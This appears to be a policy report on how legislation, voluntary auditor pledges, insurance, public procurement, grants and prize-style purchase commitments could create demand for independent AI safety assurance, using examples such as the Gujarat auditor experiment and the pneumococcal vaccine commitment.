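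Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder than checking compliance. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Applicants for a licence would have to propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them up to date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. But two licensed organisations could then reach different verdicts on the same model.

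The bill gives these organisations several reasons to be careful. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The government could see the full text. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to act. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year, far more than in Illinois.

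However, the organisations would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few would apply for a licence without this protection, since a single disaster could cause billions of dollars of damage, far more than most assurance firms could pay. The protection also means that a careless organisation could lose its licence but not its assets.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market. Its drafters seem less sure that one will appear. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many organisations hold a licence, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

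The bill has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Six companies promise to hire an auditor

The quickest new source of demand is a voluntary pledge by AI companies. Under an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to bring in outside assessors. The White House published dates on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by December 31. No date is set for the auditor to finish an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract.

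The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they will hire auditors a month before some of the audit criteria are due. The auditors could spend that month learning how the company works or helping to write the standards, but helping would be a problem because they would later be judging their own work.

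| Measure | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor judges | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes | Employer | Bias ratios, with no pass mark | Since July 2023 |
| Illinois's law | Yes | Developer | Compliance with the section on frameworks | From January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | No | Company that wants an assessment | Compliance with state law | Signed September 2026 |
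| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes, if passed | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | In committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes, if passed | Developer, from a licensed list | Whether safeguards are adequate | In committee in September 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Developer | Whether safety controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026 |

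### Who counts as an auditor?

Established audit firms quickly pointed out gaps in the accord. Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on auditors' work.

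Another auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, which is how Akerlof's problem affects sellers.

Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a requirement for accreditation would keep out some of its competitors. Their argument is still sound, because New York's experience suggests that customers who need only a report will buy the cheapest one that meets the requirement. But rules written around established firms risk favouring experience of company controls over knowledge of AI models. Desai herself says that a good assessment needs both, and that neither alone qualifies someone to assess everything.

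Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Levi and colleagues put it. Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for AI model safety. The first few audits may set the standard, which would give the developers that commission them considerable influence over it.

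The people who know most about frontier models often have ties to the companies that make them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR, an evaluator. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

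People also move in the other direction. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A rule that excluded everyone with such connections would leave very few experts in an already small field. Disclosing the connections and barring people from judging a recent employer would exclude fewer of them, though neither measure would satisfy a critic who distrusts the whole community.

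One alternative is to use contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers would have the expertise, but also a reason to find fault with a competitor or learn its secrets.

### Who chooses and who pays?

The developer picks its own auditor in Illinois, under the federal bill and under the accord. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from tying payment for its compliance audit to the result, and would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer could still choose a different auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years has $5 million at stake in every report, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The pressure is worse in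 a market with about ten customers, because losing one could cost the auditor a large part of its income.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports. They kept some plants on the old system and moved others, chosen at random, to a new one, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

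The old system barely worked. Duflo and colleagues found that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but auditors reported that only 7% did. At least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit therefore passed. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants also polluted less. The drop in pollution is the most encouraging result for supporters of mandatory AI audits, because it suggests that honest audits can change what companies do as well as what they report.

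### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The experiment gives strong reason to worry about letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but it doesn't show that AI auditors are dishonest. The published ratios in New York also bunch on the safe side of a threshold, but employers could have produced that pattern by not publishing bad results. An AI auditor with a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report than a little-known firm in Gujarat did.

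The remedy depends on someone being able to check the auditor's work. An inspector can measure the particulates from a chimney again, and the legal limit is the same for every plant. No comparable instrument measures whether a frontier model is safe. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early-warning threshold, nobody could settle the disagreement by taking a second measurement. Without such an instrument, nobody could calculate a bonus for accuracy, and a regulator could not easily tell an honest mistake from a favour to a client.

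Random assignment is also harder when there are so few auditors. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a random draw would send the same firm back one year in three. Over time every firm would probably see every developer's most sensitive secrets. Unlike a plant inspector, each new auditor would need weeks or months to learn how the company works.

The Gujarat system suits hiring software much better. There are many employers, the calculation is standard, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same answer. Suppose New York collected $22,000 from each of 500 employers, assigned the auditors itself and paid them $20,000 per audit. The remaining $1 million would pay for repeating one audit in ten. An auditor who falsified a report would face a 10% chance of being found out. If that meant losing work worth $1 million, the expected loss would be $100,000, five times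 the fee. The employer also could not reward a false report with more work. The city would still have to find the employers that say the law doesn't apply to them.

Some of this could work for frontier developers too. A second auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and whether staff followed up on incidents, and an Illinois audit will mostly cover facts like these. Central payment would be easier to arrange than random assignment. Illinois can already charge large frontier developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, and legislators could collect auditors' pay the same way. Nobody knows how much central payment would achieve by itself, because Duflo and colleagues changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together.

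## Can insurance, public purchasing or grants create demand instead?

A company may also buy safety tools because its insurer or its largest customer insists on them, or because public funding covers part of the cost. None of these incentives depends on a law requiring audits, but each removes different barriers.

### How an insurer could make testing pay

An insurer that covers losses from an AI system wants to know how likely the system is to fail. According to techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*, insurers consider the type of system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it. An insurer could require an independent evaluation and charge less if the result is good.

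The company in the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost it £5 million and other people £15 million. If the company is liable for everything, its expected loss is £400,000 a year. An insurer that adds a quarter for expenses and profit would charge £500,000. The £150,000 safety tool halves the risk, so it would halve the premium to £250,000. The company would spend £150,000 to save £250,000, and it could see the saving on its insurance bill.

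An insurer can also organise testing that companies would not organise themselves. If the 100 companies in the earlier example were all its customers, it could test the tools, recover the cost through premiums and tell every customer which one works. Insurance can therefore reduce information asymmetry and coordination failure, two of the four market failures.

Insurance does much less about harm to outsiders. If the law made the company pay only for its own £5 million loss, the tool would cut the company's premium from £125,000 to £62,500, and the company would still refuse to spend £150,000 on it. Partnership on AI likewise expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, and says it does not suit every kind of AI risk. Policies also cap payouts, so if a policy pays at most £10 million, a £10 billion disaster affects the premium no more than a £10 million one.

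The calculation also assumes that the insurer knows the tool cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, which would be hard to learn from claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and half use the tool. In an average year, the group without the tool would have ten failures and the group with it would have five. But in any given year, the group with the tool would have about a one in eight chance of having at least as many failures as the other group. The insurer would need several years of claims to be confident of the tool's effect, and by then its customers would probably have replaced their AI systems.

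Many customers may also rely on the same model. The insurer in this example expects about 15 claims a year, but if 300 of its customers use one developer's model and an update breaks it, all 300 could claim in the same week. Fire insurers limit this problem by covering buildings in different towns, but an AI insurer cannot spread its risk this way when a few developers supply most of the market.

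### What insurers cover now

*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) explains that most business insurance is "silent" on AI, meaning the policy neither promises to cover AI losses nor excludes them. A company with a silent policy may assume it is already covered. It then has little reason to buy separate AI insurance, particularly if the new insurer would want to test its systems first.

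Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says that some major insurers are starting to exclude AI risks as losses grow, and that start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to provide some of the missing coverage.

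If regulators allowed broad insurance exclusions for AI, companies could have to pay for claims themselves, which could increase demand for safety tools. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* gives the example of Wolf River Electric, an American solar company that sued Google over false statements in an AI-generated summary. But companies could also respond by using less AI, as some New York employers did when the city required audits.

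Armilla combines insurance with testing. In 2025 it began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against AI tools performing worse than expected, and it assesses each model before covering it. Armilla's example was a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time when the cover began but only 85% later. An insurer can detect such a fall by checking a few hundred answers. That sample would be too small to price a failure that happens once in 10,000 jobs, so this kind of insurance works best for common mistakes.

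Partnership on AI expects insurance and assurance to develop together. Insurers would offer lower premiums to companies that had paid for independent assurance, more companies would pay for it, and the results would help insurers price later policies. But insurers need reliable assurance before they can start, so Partnership on AI calls insurance "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance. An insurer can't give a discount for a good audit if, like other customers, it can't tell it from a bad one.

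Dawson and Wahl (2026), who work for Armilla, argue in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that insurers should base their decisions on assurance and evaluation data. Wahl accepts that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing but wants insurers to help develop evaluations now. They have an obvious commercial interest, but their proposal is sensible. An insurer loses money when an evaluation misses a serious fault, so it has more reason than most customers to care about the evaluation's quality. However, Pratt reports that fewer people at the Glasgow workshop chose insurance than legislation or transparency, though he suggests that they may have understood insurance less well.

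### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurers have sold cover against computer attacks since the late 1990s, and supporters long hoped it would improve security in the way described above. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted it for the customer's size or industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers considered particular security measures. If an insurer ignored a company's security, improving it would not have lowered the company's premium.

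*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), by Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan for the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on interviews with people in the industry and a review of earlier research. It also found that insurance had improved security less than theory predicted.

Insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020. Many began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. At a panel on AI insurance summarised by techUK (2026), Matthew McDermott said that cyber insurance had helped make security controls and incident response plans normal, because insurers asked for evidence of them. Another speaker, Lukasz Szpruch, was more sceptical.

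These accounts are compatible if insurers improve security mainly after large losses, and mainly through measures that are easy to check. An insurer can ask whether every employee uses multi-factor authentication and get a yes or no. It could also ask whether a company keeps a list of its AI systems, runs a filter or has a plan for incidents. Insurance may therefore help sell record-keeping software and filters well before it helps sell evaluations of what a model might do.

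### When the government is the customer

Governments can create demand by buying safety tools for their own AI systems, or by asking the companies that sell them AI to have it independently assured. Partnership on AI's report recommends the second approach. According to Wahl, the report calls for governments to count independent assurance in a bidder's favour now and require it of all bidders once the market is more mature.

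An audit is worth much more to a bidder if it is required than if it only improves the chance of winning. Suppose four equally good companies compete for a contract that would earn the winner £1 million. If an independent audit raises one company's chance of winning from 25% to 30%, the audit is worth £50,000 to that company, so it would not buy the careful £80,000 audit from the earlier example. If no company can bid without an audit, the audit is worth £250,000 to each, and all four would buy one. They would also settle for the careless £20,000 audit unless the government could tell it from the careful one.

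The best evidence on whether government buyers can create demand comes from defence, intelligence and policing. Karner and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, reviewed government guidance and public information about the market between August and October 2025, and carried out 15 interviews with government representatives and suppliers. That is too few interviews to show how common each problem is, and people who agree to discuss AI assurance probably know more about it than their colleagues do. But the interviewees' descriptions of how their organisations buy are more detailed than anything in the surveys of private companies.

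They found that some buyers used "assurance" to mean a narrow technical test, while others meant a process for following the rules or a review of the whole system. Many organisations had no way to decide which of these they needed or who provided it best. Some people assumed that any AI the government bought had already been assured. Several suppliers had also misjudged their customers, concentrating on frontier AI when buyers used a much wider range of systems.

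Secrecy made this harder to fix. A supplier often cannot see the training data or learn how the customer will use a system, so it cannot adapt its service. The customer may also be limited to suppliers with security clearance. Police organisations told the researchers that they could not describe their needs to the whole market, so they went back to the same few vetted companies. Start-ups with better tools may therefore never learn of those needs.

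Government purchasing was also slow. One interviewee said, "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks", because that would produce one model a decade. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in defence would not arrive until 2027. Suppliers had little reason to develop a product for a customer that offered short contracts and might not continue after the pilot.

The organisations did not all respond in the same way:

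| Buyer | How it assures its AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence organisation | Mostly in-house, with outside tools for specialist tests | It adopted AI early, had skilled staff and found few outside suppliers |
| Ministry of Defence | A mixture of in-house teams and outside firms | It lacks the staff and secure computing to do everything itself |
| Police | Outside testing for some systems; many forces are at an early stage | Forces have different needs and levels of skill |

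Suppliers can lose customers permanently when a market develops slowly. The intelligence organisation, for example, built its own methods when there were hardly any suppliers, and it still uses them now that there are more. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has published one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use for free. Some interviewees also preferred internal checks because they seemed free, whereas vetting a new company would take time.

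Police forces bought independent testing for live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. They asked the National Physical Laboratory to test it for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted the work to a private company. The laboratory could judge the company's work on the forces' behalf, and the forces were buying a measurement that people already understood. Public purchasing could work this way more widely, but it depends on having a trusted public body between the buyer and the seller.

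The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, also helped by giving buyers and suppliers a starting point for discussions, although interviewees wanted more detail. So even here, some of the demand came from a rule, though one the government had made for itself.

Public purchasing can remove uncertainty about the first customer. It can also help other buyers judge quality if the government publishes what it learns. It will do neither if officials do not know what to ask for. Karner and colleagues suggest training for the people who buy AI, a central office that tells them what kind of assurance they need, and multi-year partnerships with suppliers.

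### Britain tries to be an early customer

In August 2026 the British government opened a scheme that addresses several of these complaints. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes four competitions for small companies whose technology is past early research but still unproven. One of them, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for tools that test the security and resilience of AI agents. Winners can receive some money in advance and will own what they create, so they can sell it to other customers.

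The contracts fund research and development, including trials, and range from £250,000 to £10 million. Sovereign AI, the government unit in charge, expects most to be around £1–3 million, according to its *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. A contract of that size would pay for a substantial trial.

The scheme's first two contracts did not go to safety tools. On December 2, the Cabinet Office announced that Arondite had won £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models, and Doubleword £2 million to make AI cheaper to run (*British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). By then the scheme had grown to £180 million. A second round was due to open on December 7 (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026).

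The government has other ways of paying for trials. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) reported that public money would support a test of how AI agents behave among simulated colleagues and adversaries before anyone uses them for real work.

A trial does not guarantee later sales, however. Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) says the broader test will be whether the scheme leads to lasting public contracts or only to isolated pilots. Karner and colleagues heard the same worry from suppliers a year earlier. A tool that finishes a successful £2 million trial may reach level 7 on the readiness scale, but the department that ran the trial still needs a budget to buy it.

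### Paying in advance or paying for results

Governments can also fund safety tools that they do not intend to use. If a government gives a grant, it pays for the work in advance and bears the loss if the work fails. The company bears that loss under a pull mechanism, such as a prize, because the government pays only for a result.

Suppose two companies could each spend £2 million trying to build a tool. The first has a 30% chance of success and the second 10%, but only the companies know this. A government that offers grants may fund both. If it instead offers a £10 million prize, each company will use what it knows about its own chances to decide whether to try. The first can expect £3 million on average and will try, while the second can expect only £1 million and will not.

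But the first company has to find £2 million before it can win anything, and it has a 70% chance of losing that money. Many small assurance firms could not take that risk. Grants therefore suit start-ups and early research, while prizes suit companies that can raise money and are fairly close to a result.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted the British government to use both. They proposed £10 million in seed grants for promising tools that were not ready to become prototypes, along with free use of public computers. A further £50 million would go to pull mechanisms, and private donors would match some of the public money. They hoped prizes would attract extra investment, citing a NASA competition for lunar landers that offered $2 million in prizes and led to $20 million of investment in total.

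That ratio of ten to one includes money that losing teams spent as well as money that produced a working lander, so it is less of a bargain for the taxpayer than it sounds. It is also a poor guide to AI safety tools, because a team that builds a lander gains publicity and may find other customers in the space industry, while a start-up that fails to win a prize for cryptographic proofs may have nobody else to sell them to.

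### What the British government funded

The UK government did something close to the first half of this plan in September 2025, when it announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI systems. It said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026.

There is no public sign that it did. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the fund as active on July 28 but still said it "will issue" the £11 million. No opening notice or list of winners seems to have appeared by early December. The reorganisation of government departments in July may explain some of the delay, though the government did launch the consortium it had promised in the same document as the fund. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*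 (2026) promised details "in the coming months" of new support for AI verification, which checks developers' claims about their systems.

The fund would have been small even if it had arrived on time. Divided equally among Britain's 84 specialist assurance firms, £11 million would give each about £131,000, which might pay for one or two engineers for a year. Delays to public funding, like delays to laws, can also add to the uncertainty the funding is meant to reduce. A firm that had budgeted for a grant in spring would have had to find the money elsewhere.

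More money has gone to research. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The project's funding totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute also has a Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). These grants support work that no ordinary business would buy, and the work does not have to become a product.

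ARIA, the public research agency, has come closer to paying for a product that must pass a test. It offers each team that builds a cybersecurity product £2.5 million to £3.5 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, AI will then check the product, and a separate team will use AI tools to attack it. The money is still a grant, but a government could use the same kind of attack to decide who wins a prize.

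Britain has therefore tried grants and early contracts, but the £50 million for pull mechanisms has no obvious equivalent.

### How donors bought a vaccine in advance

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines as an example of successful pull funding. Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, which kill many young children in poor countries. Drug companies had little reason to build factories to supply these countries because they could not be sure anyone would pay for the vaccines.

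In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if someone makes it. The donors first specified the vaccine they would buy. It had to protect against the strains that cause at least 60% of serious cases in its target region, including three named strains, and it needed World Health Organization approval.

Companies then signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine. They could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the donors added $3.50 to the price of the early doses. Each company's share of the donors' $1.5 billion matched the share it promised to supply of a target of 200 million doses a year. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million from the fund, enough to add $3.50 to about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. After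 that, the companies had to keep supplying the vaccine for $3.50 or less.

The companies received the extra payments only when poor countries chose to buy the vaccine. The price limit also meant that countries could afford to keep buying it after the donors' money had run out.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then three vaccines were available, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Use in the poorer countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

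This comparison supports the case for the commitment but does not prove that the commitment caused the difference, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. Kremer had also helped develop the idea behind the commitment. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors overpaid two companies that already earned large sums from the vaccine in rich countries.

GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were also well advanced before the first contracts. The commitment gave the companies a reason to build factories and sell at a low price, but it did not have to motivate them to solve a difficult scientific problem. This suggests a similar commitment would work better for AI safety tools that are almost ready than for those at level 3 or 4.

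### Could a contract specify a safety tool?

A pull mechanism needs a test that separates useful tools from useless ones. Some safety tools are much closer to having such a test than others.

| Tool | What the contract could pay for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for one industry | Few mistakes on secret samples of real traffic that experts have labelled | Traffic and attacks change |
| Watermark detector | Correct answers after a fixed list of edits | People find new ways to edit |
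| Cryptographic proof | A valid proof for a model of a stated size, at a stated cost | The proof does not show that the test was a good one |
| Interpretability tool | Finding faults that researchers have hidden in test models | Natural faults may look different |
| Judgement that a frontier model is safe | No agreed test exists | – |

A contract for a filter could set exact requirements, such as missing at most 5% of harmful chemistry questions and flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. If the filter flagged none of 30,000 harmless questions in a test, the buyer could be 95% confident that it met the second requirement. Each question costs very little to run, unlike a long task for an AI agent, so most of the expense would be finding chemists to label the questions.

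The filter would still need customers. Suppose a government set aside £10 million to pay £50,000 towards each of the first 200 annual subscriptions, provided the customer paid the other £50,000. In return, the supplier would agree to charge no more than £60,000 a year afterwards. Customers paying half the price would have a reason to refuse a tool they didn't need, so their purchases would be evidence of demand, which a prize for passing a laboratory test would not provide.

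However, the government could not copy the vaccine's ten-year contract. A vaccine that works this year will probably work next year, but a filter may fail against a new attack or on a new model. The supplier would have to pass a new test every year to keep receiving payments, and someone would have to write each test.

For vaccines, the World Health Organization already had an approval system that donors and companies trusted. AI has nothing as well established, and the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement is still new. Governments that want to pay for results may therefore first have to give grants to the people who can measure them.
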